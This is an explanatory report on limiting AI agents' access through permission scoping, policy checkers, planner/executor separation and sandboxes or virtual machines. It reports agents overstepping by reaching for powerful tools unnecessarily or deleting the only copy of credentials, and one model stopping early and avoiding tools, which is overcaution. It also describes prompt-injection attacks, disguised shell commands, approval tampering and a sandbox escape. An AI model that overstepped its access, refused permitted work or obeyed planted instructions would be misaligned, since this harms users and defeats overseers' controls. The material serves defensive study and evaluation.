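Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake. With no help it finished only 19.9% of scenarios by any means, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. It often wrote that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. Stopping is the better failure where a wrong action would do serious harm, but it leaves the user to change the record. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the contrast between early use of the more powerful tools and safe completion is more informative than the exact rates.

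Developers can also train models to prefer less powerful tools. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for succeeding with ordinary tools and penalized them most for using a powerful tool before trying any ordinary one. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

Such training may not carry over to unfamiliar work. Tu and Tu trained another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks of their own. On 500 new tasks in the same simulated environment, the share of attempts in which it finished the work without exceeding its authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. But on the 544 scenarios by Yang and colleagues, its rate of unnecessary powerful-tool use barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. That rate fell to 38.1% only after training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on those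 scenarios. The 98.5% comes from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the model from that run scored 97.6% and the other two scored about 86%.

### Working out permissions from the request

All these methods leave the decision with the agent or with something that watches it. A company could instead use separate software that reads each request and grants only the permissions it needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, by Halil Burak Noyan, tests such a system on 600 requests from an invented company with six departments. Each request is labeled with the smallest set of permissions it needs, chosen from 15 that include reading the database and sending email outside the company.

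The system grants a permission only if the employee's department may hold it and a classifier predicts that this request needs it. The classifier is a small language model that runs on the company's own machines. Noyan trained it on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The same test included Anthropic's much larger Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given six examples.

| Classifier | Requests with an unnecessary permission | Requests missing a necessary one |
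|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Haiku granted more permissions than the small model, so it would have blocked half as many tasks but left more permissions an attacker could use. For each model, raising the confidence required to grant a permission left an attacker fewer permissions but blocked more tasks, and lowering it did the reverse.

Noyan measured the security benefit by giving each permission a weight of 1 to 3 for its danger and comparing each method with an agent that held all 15 permissions. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the total weight, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Two agents in the same department may have very different tasks, so department limits must allow what both need, while the classifier can treat them separately.

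The 84.4% includes permissions that the system should have granted. A system that granted nothing would score 100%, so the figure means little without the rate of blocked tasks, which was 23% for the combined system. Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be missing a permission, and the average precision, which is the share of granted permissions that were necessary, had to be at least 0.90. No setting met both.

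A better classifier might not help much, because some of the permissions were too coarse. The "read the database" permission, which covered both harmless tables and confidential ones, accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. Splitting it by sensitivity would let the software grant access to only the harmless tables.

The test also left out a difficulty particular to agents, which can discover halfway through a task that they need access to something else. Each request had a fixed answer, and no agent carried out the work. In practice, an agent that lacks a permission could ask for it, which would turn some of the 23% into interruptions instead of failures. A request can also contain an attacker's text, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, and the classifier would then grant whatever permissions were needed to follow that text.

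### When no permission set is the smallest

The methods so far assume that a task has one correct set of permissions. That can be false even when everyone agrees on the steps. Suppose an agent needs to read a calendar, and the provider offers only two permissions:

- P = {read calendar, edit calendar}
- Q = {read calendar, read email}

The agent can do the task with either P or Q, but not with less than one of them. Only P lets it edit the calendar, and only Q lets it read email. Neither permission contains the other, so both are minimal, but there is no single minimum. Least privilege rules out granting both, but it doesn't determine which one to grant. The owner has to decide whether a wrongly edited calendar would be worse than leaked email.

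To look for such cases, Xu grouped related operations in Google's and Microsoft's published permission tables into tasks and calculated every minimal set of permissions for each task. About 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office and account services, had more than one minimal set, compared with 3.2% for Google, whose permissions are more finely divided. Xu derived the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the rates in real use may differ.

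In Google's data service BigQuery, for example, an agent that needs to read basic information about a project can use either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services, and 144 of those operations can change something. The other is nominally read-only and covers more, 565 operations in 27 services, but Xu's method classifies only 61 of them as able to change something.

Simple rankings of permissions hide these choices. Microsoft rates each permission from 1 to 4. For the task of listing and creating records of which programs may access what, one minimal permission covers 355 addresses in Microsoft's interface and another covers 11, yet both are rated 4.

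Xu also asked six leading models to choose from lists that mixed minimal permission sets with larger ones. The models picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Xu then compared the options on four measures: the number of operations, how many of them could change something, the number of services, and whether the set included administrative powers. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the model's choice on all four measures and better on at least one, which a benchmark that checked only for minimal sets would miss. In a separate test where every option was minimal, the models chose the narrowest one 79.9% of the time when told how many operations each option covered, up from 54.6% when they weren't told.

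A provider can remove a conflict by adding a permission that covers only what the two alternatives share, such as reading the calendar. Until it does, Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. That would help an administrator setting up an agent that will run for months, but it would add a harder question to each prompt for a user who already gets them often. An organisation could avoid this by deciding once which risk it prefers, for example by choosing broad rights to read over narrow rights to change things.

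### Elastic least privilege

If nobody can state N exactly in advance, the owner could set a range and let the agent's access move within it. Parkinson and colleagues call their version elastic least privilege. The scheme has three parts:

- a baseline, which the agent always holds
- an envelope, which the agent's owner sets as the most it can obtain without a change of policy
- a ceiling, which the organisation's security team sets to forbid certain combinations altogether

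The ceiling in their example forbids any session from combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things, a combination much like Willison's lethal trifecta. Each of the three still counts toward the ceiling after the access that introduced it ends, because the agent may remember what it read.

Between the baseline and the envelope, the agent obtains access on a lease. More powerful access has shorter leases: 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in the example. While it holds extra access, the agent spends from a budget that slowly refills. The rate of spending is

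ρ = s × Σ h·w

where the sum runs over every extra permission the agent holds. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. If a session has a fraction φ of the properties in that combination, s = 1/(1 − φ), so s is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

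Suppose the agent has to repair a failing build in a public project. It has already read public bug reports, which are untrusted text, so s = 1.5 and permission to read the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public project also lets the agent send data out, which raises s to 3. Holding both permissions then costs 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or about 14 after a small surcharge for the recent first request. An agent that reads for six minutes, then holds both permissions for six minutes and gives them up, spends 93 units. Asking for both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would cost 240.

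In a second example, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private project a minute. Each request makes it use up its budget faster, from 3.5 units a minute for the first project to 49.3 for all eight, and it has too little budget for a ninth. The ceiling blocks its attempt to publish, and when the budget runs out it loses access to all eight projects. These figures come from a simulation with parameters that Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea. Nobody has yet tested the full system with a real agent.

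The budget limits how much access an agent can hold, regardless of what the model does. Ignoring s and h, which only make access use more of the budget, the total weight of extra access multiplied by the minutes held can't exceed the starting budget plus refills. With the example's budget of 600 units and refill of 5 a minute, the limit for an hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units, unless the owner approves more. That is enough to read 15 projects for the whole hour. Limiting exposure doesn't limit harm, though, because an agent can leak a file in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore put irreversible actions under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

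The ceiling can also block legitimate work. An agent that has read both public bug reports and private code can't publish anything in that session, even if the user asked it to move some of the private code into a public project. The owner would have to approve an exception.

The proposal replaces one difficult decision with several easier ones. The owner no longer has to predict every file a task will need, but still has to choose the range. The security team has to choose the forbidden combinations, and somebody has to label the tools that handle sensitive data or send it out. If the agent leases the same permission in task after task, the system suggests adding it to the baseline. It also suggests removing unused permissions. Even if each addition is reasonable, the total may grow too large, which is how people's own accounts become over-privileged.

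The agent also sees the costs, so it can choose a method that uses less of its budget. When the labelling experiment tested this part without enforcing a budget, the costs mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Much of the benefit would therefore depend on enforcing the limits outside the model. This enforcement works only if all the agent's access goes through the system that issues the leases. If the agent found a working cloud key in a file on the laptop, it could use the key without drawing on its budget.

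## Checking each action against a policy

A limit such as a budget of leases needs something outside the model to enforce it. The usual answer is a checker placed between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an email, and the harness holds it back.
2. The checker compares the action's name and arguments with a policy. Some checkers also consider where the data in the arguments came from.
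3. If the policy permits the action, the harness runs it and returns the result. If not, the agent receives a refusal and can try something else.

The source of the data matters because one tool can have two roles. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, and that strangers can leave instructions there.

A developer could tell the model to follow the policy. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested this with three models, instructing them to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 proposed operations five times, and 94.7% of the attempts to disguise a forbidden operation got through. This figure overstates how careless the models were, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its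 own request. The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting that minimises randomness, they gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A conventional program that applies written rules gives the same answer every time, although that answer can still be wrong if the rules are flawed.

### A rule for a typed tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a checker of this kind. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. In simplified form, a rule that lets an agent post only to the Slack user "alice" looks like this:

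```
allow send_slack_msg
when  to == "alice"
else  return an error message
```

A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match text against a pattern. When the agent proposes a call, Progent collects the rules for that tool, checks the ones that forbid calls first and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, it refuses the call. The agent normally receives an error that explains why, but a rule can instead stop the agent or ask the user.

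In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs three more tools. A language model proposes a wider policy, then narrows it once the agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice". One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt. The agent then posts the summary as the user wanted.

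To stop planted text from quietly widening the policy, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. If the new policy P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

then it allows nothing new, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change needs approval. In tests, only 6% of updates did.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the emails, bank records, travel data and Slack messages that an agent reads. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before. The researchers simulated a careless user who accepted every expansion of the policy, so the approval step did not contribute to these results. The initial policy, which the model wrote before reading any outside text,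 cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% by itself. When a person reviewed every policy, no attacks succeeded.

The agent in the main tests ran on GPT-4o, an old model with little resistance to attacks. Only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without Progent, and 0.5% succeeded with it, so a deployer with a more resistant model gains less from Progent.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that planted text may lead the update mechanism to loosen them. The solver detects any loosening, but somebody still has to refuse it. Progent also can't prevent harm through permitted calls. An attacker who can't make the agent send an email may still distort the summary it posts.

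### Shell commands and mouse clicks

The Slack rule is easy to write because the tool's definition states what the tool does and which argument holds the recipient. A shell tool usually takes the whole command as a single argument. A rule could allow any command that begins with `git status`, but `git status; rm notes.txt` begins the same way and then deletes a file. Banning semicolons would block that command, but a command such as `python build.py` doesn't show what the script will do, and the agent may have written the script a minute earlier.

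Jing used 117 disguised operations to test a checker that compared the text of each command with its rules. Some operations wrote a forbidden path in an unusual form, hid a name in an environment variable or changed a file through Python instead of the shell. The checker let 43.6% of the operations through.

Jing proposes instead that the agent submit a structured intent, which names an operation from a fixed list and gives full paths and typed arguments. When the checker accepted only structured intents, 22.2% of attacks got through, but only 18 attacks could take this form, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.0% to 45.2%. Structured intents are also typed tools, so they bring back the fixed catalogue that a shell was supposed to replace.

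A correct decision can still go wrong if the action changes afterwards. An early version of Jing's checker approved the description of an action without locking the contents of the script. The agent could get approval, replace the script and run the new one. Two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied each approval to a digital fingerprint of the file. Rechecking the fingerprint just before execution raised the share of blocked tampering attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%.

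A click contains even less information about its effect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same click at the same point on the screen could log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site. Shi and colleagues leave screen control out of Progent but suggest that a future version could confine clicks to one region of the screen. However, the region is a poor guide to what a click does once a window moves or a dialog box appears.

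For browsers, a better place to check is the requests that the browser sends to websites. ceLLMate, described by Christodorescu and colleagues, applies its rules there. Posting a comment on GitLab issue 745, for example, produces a request that a rule can recognise, however the agent moves the mouse. The approach relies on website developers to describe what their sites' requests mean. It is also difficult to extend to desktop programs, where Foerster and colleagues find no equivalent layer of messages to intercept.

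### Writing the plan before reading untrusted text

Another approach is to settle the agent's actions before any stranger's text can influence them. CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the work between two language models and an interpreter:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a Python program that contains the tool calls the task will need.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step needs information from an email or web page, a quarantined model extracts it. This second model can't call any tools.
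3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. It can refuse to send a confidential document to an unauthorised address, for instance, even if the quarantined model supplied that address.

With CaMeL, planted text can't add a tool call, because the model that writes the calls never reads the text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the downside as modest and finds CaMeL much more secure than simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text or removing tools that the task doesn't need.

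An attacker can still corrupt the values that the program uses. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an agent that controls a front door. The owner asks the agent to give their daughter access, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But the attacker has added a line with a different ID to the message, so the agent gives the attacker access. A policy could require IDs to come from a trusted source, but it would also block the owner's request, which depends on using the ID in the message.

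A fixed plan also fails when the steps themselves depend on untrusted text. The privileged model can't plan the steps in the emailed to-do list, for example, because it isn't allowed to read them. Progent can add the steps later if someone approves them. Much of the work that developers choose a shell for has the same problem. An agent fixing a bug decides what to do next from the code and test results, which may include text from strangers.

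### Planning every click in advance

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to screen control, which looks like the worst case for a fixed plan because an agent normally needs a new screenshot to choose each click. Their planner has no access to the screen, so it writes a program with branches for whatever the agent might find. To look up a weather forecast, for example, the program first checks whether a browser is open and whether it shows a weather site. At each check, a quarantined model describes the screen and a second call compares the description with the planner's prediction. The interpreter then follows the matching branch, and the quarantined model supplies the coordinates for any click.

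These plans average 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses.

Foerster and colleagues report that the system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The figure comes from the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. With the defence, the system solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28.4%) on a single attempt. A user would need some way to tell which attempt had worked, and the failed attempts might have changed something on a real computer.

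The reported improvement of up to 19% for small models has a similar weakness, because it compares three attempts with the defence to one attempt without it. On a single attempt, the small model UI-TARS solved 51 tasks with the defence and 60 without it.

Better planners may recover some of the loss. On a set of 17 tasks, the number solved ranged from 4 to 12 depending on the planner. Changing the model that looked at the screen made little difference. The best planner was GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models.

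An attacker can't add actions to the agent's plan, but can steer the agent down the wrong branch of it. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step to accept cookies, so the agent clicked the notice and went to the attacker's site. One additional check caught this attack in six of ten runs and wrongly stopped four of 17 harmless tasks. Another caught it in five of ten runs and wrongly stopped three of the 17 tasks. The study gives no overall attack success rate. Stealing data would be harder, because the plan would already have to include reading something private and sending something out, and the attacker would have to corrupt both steps.

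### Rules about where information has been

Mandatory access control is an older security method in which the system enforces central rules that individual programs can't override. Ji and colleagues apply it to agents in a framework called SEAgent. Each tool has labels that show, among other things, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its effects are, and whether its output is trustworthy or personal. As the agent works, SEAgent records which tools have passed information to the agent, and its rules forbid particular sequences of tool use. One rule blocks any write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity once the agent has received unfiltered text from outside. Another blocks email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data.

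SEAgent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero with four rules. It allows any action that no rule forbids, while Progent blocks actions by default. SEAgent therefore needs far fewer rules, but a missing or incorrect label can let a harmful action through.

Broad rules can also cause false denials, which are refusals of legitimate actions. If posting to Slack counted as moderately sensitive, SEAgent would block the emailed to-do list along with the attack. On API-Bank, a benchmark of harmless tasks, Ji and colleagues found no false denials in tasks that used one or two tools and a rate of 5.13% in tasks that used more. In a separate test that included SEAgent's memory system, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3%.

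The false denials occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false denials, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also give attackers a way in.

A shell would be difficult to label because one command may only list files and the next may send them to an outside server. If the label reflected the worst a shell can do, the first rule would block every shell command after the agent had read a web page.

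### Separating the planner from the executor

Jing's study comes closest to covering an agent with a whole computer, because it lets the agent submit any shell command. It uses the accounting principle of separation of duties, under which nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate determines whether it is allowed, an executor runs approved actions, and an auditor reviews the records. The agent can't modify the gate, its policy or the records.

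The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal operations, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attempts to tamper with approvals and 32 deliberate faults. The main result is about the 117 disguised attacks that could run.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks permitted |
|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% |
| Rules on the command's text | 43.6% |
| Full set of checks | 30.8% |
| Full set of checks and a sandbox | 7.7% |

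The policy checks still let 36 attacks through, and the sandbox stopped 27 of those. In the sandbox, the operating system refuses any attempt to write to a forbidden directory. It doesn't try to interpret the command, so disguising the command doesn't help.

The sandbox also caused all the false denials, refusing six of the 54 normal operations (11.1%, 95% confidence interval 5.2% to 22.2%). The gate allowed files in both the workspace and a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's own directory. A deployer could probably remove many of these refusals by making the two boundaries match.

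Jing calculated the 7.7% from a model of how the sandbox would behave, so it is less reliable than it looks. When Jing ran the relevant attacks in the real sandbox, five of the 66 that tested it (7.6%) took effect. The rate was almost the same, but these weren't the five attacks the model had predicted. One was a true escape, which deleted a file on another drive. The full system also permitted 23.0% of openly dangerous operations, again counting requests for approval as approvals.

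### What the checks cost

The table sets the main results side by side.

| System | Attack success | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% to 1.0% | Little change in tasks completed |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | Nearly all attacks stopped | Modest loss |
| CaMeL for screens, OSWorld | No overall rate; new actions impossible | Kept 28.4% of solved tasks in one attempt, 56.9% in five |
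| SEAgent, AgentDojo | 39.1% to 0% | False denials of 0% to 5.13% on API-Bank |
| Jing's gate and sandbox | 98.3% to 7.7% | False denials of 11.1% |

We can't rank the systems by these figures. On AgentDojo, an attack fails if the model ignores the planted text, so the undefended rate is already only about 40%. Jing assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent and starts from the harmful action, so the 7.7% was measured against a much stronger attacker. The performance figures aren't comparable either, because Foerster and colleagues count completed tasks, while Jing counts single operations. If each operation had an independent 11.1% chance of refusal, a task with ten operations would have a 69% chance of at least one refusal. In practice, refusals would cluster around certain directories, and the agent could sometimes find another permitted way to finish.

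The three systems with the best results all got them on AgentDojo, where agents use typed tools. The two studies of broader interfaces found either a much larger loss of performance or a heavy dependence on the sandbox. Checking actions against a policy therefore works best where the interface is narrow. When an agent has a shell, a deployer can still check the few actions that have a clear form, such as publishing a release, but needs another kind of limit for everything else.

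The added computation is a minor drawback by comparison. SEAgent's policy checks took about three to six milliseconds, and Jing's gate used no model. CaMeL for screens used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

### Limiting autonomy as well as access

All of these tools check whether an action is permitted. Some security specialists also want to limit how much an agent can decide or set in motion without a person. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calls this "least agency", meaning that an agent should have no more freedom to act alone than its task requires. Two agents with the same permissions can differ in how freely they act if one acts immediately and the other has to present its plan first. In the clean-up that destroyed the only copy of some live credentials, requiring the agent to show the user its list of deletions first would have given the user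 a chance to save the file without reducing the agent's access.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, focuses more on agents that influence one another. Suppose one agent can write to a request queue, and a second agent reads the queue and can approve access to the payroll. The first agent's permissions don't cover the payroll, but it may be able to get someone access through the second agent. Separation of duties offers little protection if the agent that proposes an action can persuade the approving agent to allow it.

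Parisel's method maps these links before a company deploys its agents. It first measures how far apart two resources are in the company's structure:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive the resources are. The distance between two resources is 0.5 to 1 if they are in different departments, and 0.125 to 0.25 if they are in different teams of the same department. The method links two agents if they can communicate or if one can write something that the other reads, provided the actions involved span at least a distance the company has chosen. It then counts everything the linked agents can do as part of the first agent's autonomy.

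This is close to what Miller and Shapiro meant by authority. Parisel adds a way to calculate it from a company's records and explicitly considers the power to approve. The method has no experimental results yet, and it cautiously treats every channel between two agents as open in both directions. It also measures how far an agent's influence extends across the company rather than how much damage it could do, so reading a file and deleting it count as the same place, at a distance of zero.

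## Isolated and disposable computers

In Jing's tests of disguised commands, a sandbox stopped most of the commands that the policy checks had let through, without interpreting any of them. A deployer can go further by giving the agent complete freedom inside a computer that holds almost nothing to damage or leak. The agent can then install software, write programs and delete files there without asking anyone.

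This approach shrinks R, everything the agent can bring about, by leaving things out of the computer instead of forbidding actions. The deployer doesn't have to predict which commands the agent will run, only which files, programs and connections the task involves. For a bug fix, that is mostly one project folder, but for a request such as "find out what we agreed with this supplier", predicting what the agent will need is almost as hard as predicting its commands.

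Starting with a full laptop and taking the secrets away is much harder. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, points out that desktop operating systems offer no good way to give an agent access to everything except the password manager, the bank and the cloud credentials. Separate user accounts would help, but most people do all their work in one. Alpert prefers to run agents in cloud environments and virtual machines. Alpert also sees promise in browsers, which already keep each website's login data away from other sites and could let a user choose which sites an agent may use.

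### What each boundary shares with the host

The strength of an isolated environment depends largely on how much it shares with the host, the computer it runs on. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program must go through the kernel to open a file or send data, and a flaw in how the kernel handles such a request may let a program escape.

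An operating-system sandbox runs a program directly on the host and has the kernel refuse certain requests. Seatbelt does this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The program starts almost as fast as usual and can use any software installed on the host, but it shares the host's kernel and can read any files that the rules don't hide.

A container gives a program its own file system and its own view of what is running, but ordinary containers still use the host's kernel. gVisor is a substitute kernel that handles most of the container's requests itself, so the agent's code has much less contact with the host's kernel. Some software runs more slowly under gVisor, and some fails because gVisor doesn't reproduce every kernel feature.

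A virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. A hypervisor, the program that divides the physical hardware between the virtual machine and the host, adds a barrier that an agent would still have to get through after taking over the virtual machine's kernel. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* ranks this separation as the strongest among the options it compares. A full virtual machine has to boot an operating system, while micro-VMs such as Firecracker use a stripped-down version to save time and memory.

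A language isolate is a compartment inside the engine that runs a programming language, typically JavaScript. Many isolates can run in one process, each with its own memory. Code in an isolate can use only the functions the engine provides. Isolates start very quickly and use few resources, but they can't run ordinary Linux programs, and a flaw in the engine could expose one isolate's data to another.

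| Boundary | What it shares with the host | Start-up cost | Software it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel, installed programs and permitted files | Almost none | Whatever the host has |
| Ordinary container | Kernel | Low | Most Linux programs |
| Container with gVisor | A small part of the kernel | Low | Most Linux programs, some more slowly |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, through the hypervisor | A full boot, or less for a micro-VM | Nearly anything written for its operating system |
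| Language isolate | Kernel and language engine | Very low | Programs in the engine's language |

The differences matter more as models improve. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) cites research on language models learning to escape sandboxes as a reason to offer micro-VMs for higher-risk work.

Even a strong boundary protects only what the deployer has left outside it. A virtual machine that can open the user's whole home folder exposes more private data than a simple sandbox that hides the folder. When a configuration mistake connected Anthropic's cybersecurity tests to the internet, the models could reach real systems without breaking through anything.

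### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main products. When its chat service, claude.ai, writes and runs code, the code runs on Anthropic's servers rather than on the user's machine, in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. With this design, the company is mainly concerned with the older security problem of protecting its own systems and keeping customers separate from one another.

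This is the most restrictive of the three designs and the least useful for long projects. The agent cannot access the files on the user's computer, and its workspace does not last beyond the session. Someone who wants help with a large folder has to upload the relevant files, download the results and start again next time.

Claude Code runs on the developer's own computer. To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic added a sandbox for shell commands, which uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap. The sandbox limits where commands can write and, by default, blocks their network access. The agent works mostly without interruption and asks for approval only when it needs something outside these limits.

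The sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures convenience, not attacks prevented. Fewer prompts could also improve security, because each remaining prompt concerns something unusual, but only if developers read these prompts more carefully than they read the old ones.

A sandbox like this needs to limit both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the developer's private keys. Without file limits, it could escape and regain the network. For example, it could add a command to the shell's startup file. The next time the developer opened a terminal, the command would run outside the sandbox with all the developer's authority.

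The built-in sandbox also covers only part of Claude Code. It restricts shell commands and any programs they start, but Claude's own functions for reading and editing files run outside it, under separate permission rules. Connectors to other software and hooks, which are commands a user has set to run automatically at certain points, also run outside it, with no such limits. Anthropic therefore advises against relying on the sandbox alone for unattended work. To confine all of Claude Code, a developer can use a separate package, still in beta, that puts it inside the same kind of sandbox, or run it in a container or virtual machine.

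The first serious failures happened before any of these limits applied. Claude Code has developers confirm that they trust a project's folder when they open it, but it used to read the project's settings first. An attacker could put a hook in those settings that ran as soon as a developer started Claude Code, even if the developer had downloaded the project only to review a proposed change. Anthropic received three reports of flaws like this between mid-2025 and January 2026. It fixed each one by changing Claude Code to not read the project's settings until the developer had accepted the folder.

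### A virtual machine on the user's desktop

Anthropic uses a full virtual machine as the fixed boundary for Claude Cowork's office users. Cowork mounts a folder that the user chooses and a folder of Claude's settings, which makes both available inside the virtual machine. The agent can't see any other files on the user's computer, and the user's passwords and keys stay in that computer's secure storage.

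Two of the machine's six isolation mechanisms run outside its kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained administrator rights inside the machine. The agent could damage the mounted folder but could not directly reach the rest of the disk.

Cowork offers three kinds of access to a mounted folder: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The last would have prevented the agent in the clean-up example from deleting the backup. However, an agent with this access can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them. Companies can also restrict which folders their staff may mount.

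Mounting a folder can expose files outside it through symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A link inside the chosen folder could point to the user's private keys elsewhere on the disk. If the software checks only the link's own location before following it, the check passes and the agent gets the keys. The software has to follow the link first and check where it leads.

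In the original version of Cowork, the agent loop, which the harness runs, was also inside the virtual machine, so no process outside it could exempt a command from running there. This was an advantage over Claude Code, where a more privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside. A planted instruction or a tired user might cause that process to make an exception.

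With that design, Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host but still runs code inside the machine, so Claude can now explain a failure to the user and help fix it. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can use. That seems right for code, but the loop's decisions now happen outside the machine, so security depends more on Anthropic's own software. The company reports that its custom components have failed, while standard ones such as hypervisors have held up.

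Anthropic also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine. They had been difficult to audit, they broke when the machine updated, and some needed to reach a database or other program on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user installs. This is a larger exception than moving the loop, because a connector on the host may have all the user's ambient authority. If the agent can ask a connector to open any file, the virtual machine does not restrict that request.

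### Hosted containers and isolates

Other companies have also separated the agent loop from the place where code runs. Carey and Carroll call these two parts the brain and the hands. They write that early in 2026 developers normally put the whole agent in a container, but within months many had moved the loop outside.

OpenAI's version runs entirely on OpenAI's servers. The model proposes shell commands, OpenAI's service passes them to a container, and the output returns to the model. The developer uploads files to the container and can put structured data in a small database there. Xu and colleagues recommend uploading data this way mainly because a model works better when it opens only what it needs than when the developer pastes everything into its prompt. It also requires someone to choose which files to upload. The container starts without the developer's laptop files, so forgetting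 to upload one causes an under-grant, which the agent is likely to report. If the agent ran on the laptop instead, forgetting to hide a file would cause an over-grant, which may go unnoticed.

Cost could push developers back towards sharing. Carey and Carroll argue that there is far too little computing capacity to give every user's agent its own container, and that isolates are the way to support hundreds of millions of agents. Cloudflare sells isolates, and the article gives no figures for the shortage. Cost still matters for least privilege, because people will run more agents on the computer they already have if a separate one is expensive.

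Cloudflare's system gives each agent a durable file system and two places to run commands. An isolate handles work such as editing files, processing data and managing a project's history, and translates shell commands into JavaScript. A container handles anything that requires a full Linux system, such as a compiled program. The model chooses between them based on a description of each. Cloudflare's goal is for agents to need the container for less than 10% of their work.

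The isolate and the container share the same files, so an agent that uses the isolate can still reach the same data. If the agent may switch to the container at any time, its authority includes everything the container can do. A deployer who wants the security benefit as well as the savings could offer only the isolate and add the container for tasks that turn out to need it.

### A separate account in Windows

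Microsoft has been building isolation into Windows. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an agent workspace, where an agent has its own user account and Windows session, including a desktop. The separate account removes much of the agent's ambient authority, because Windows checks the agent's permissions instead of the user's.

*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* makes a general case for this design. People seldom give even someone they trust full use of their account, so the essay proposes treating an agent as another user of the computer, with its own home folder and access to anything else only by explicit permission. It also objects to letting agents share a person's screen, where private messages and notifications may appear. A separate desktop avoids that problem and still lets the agent use software that has only a graphical interface.

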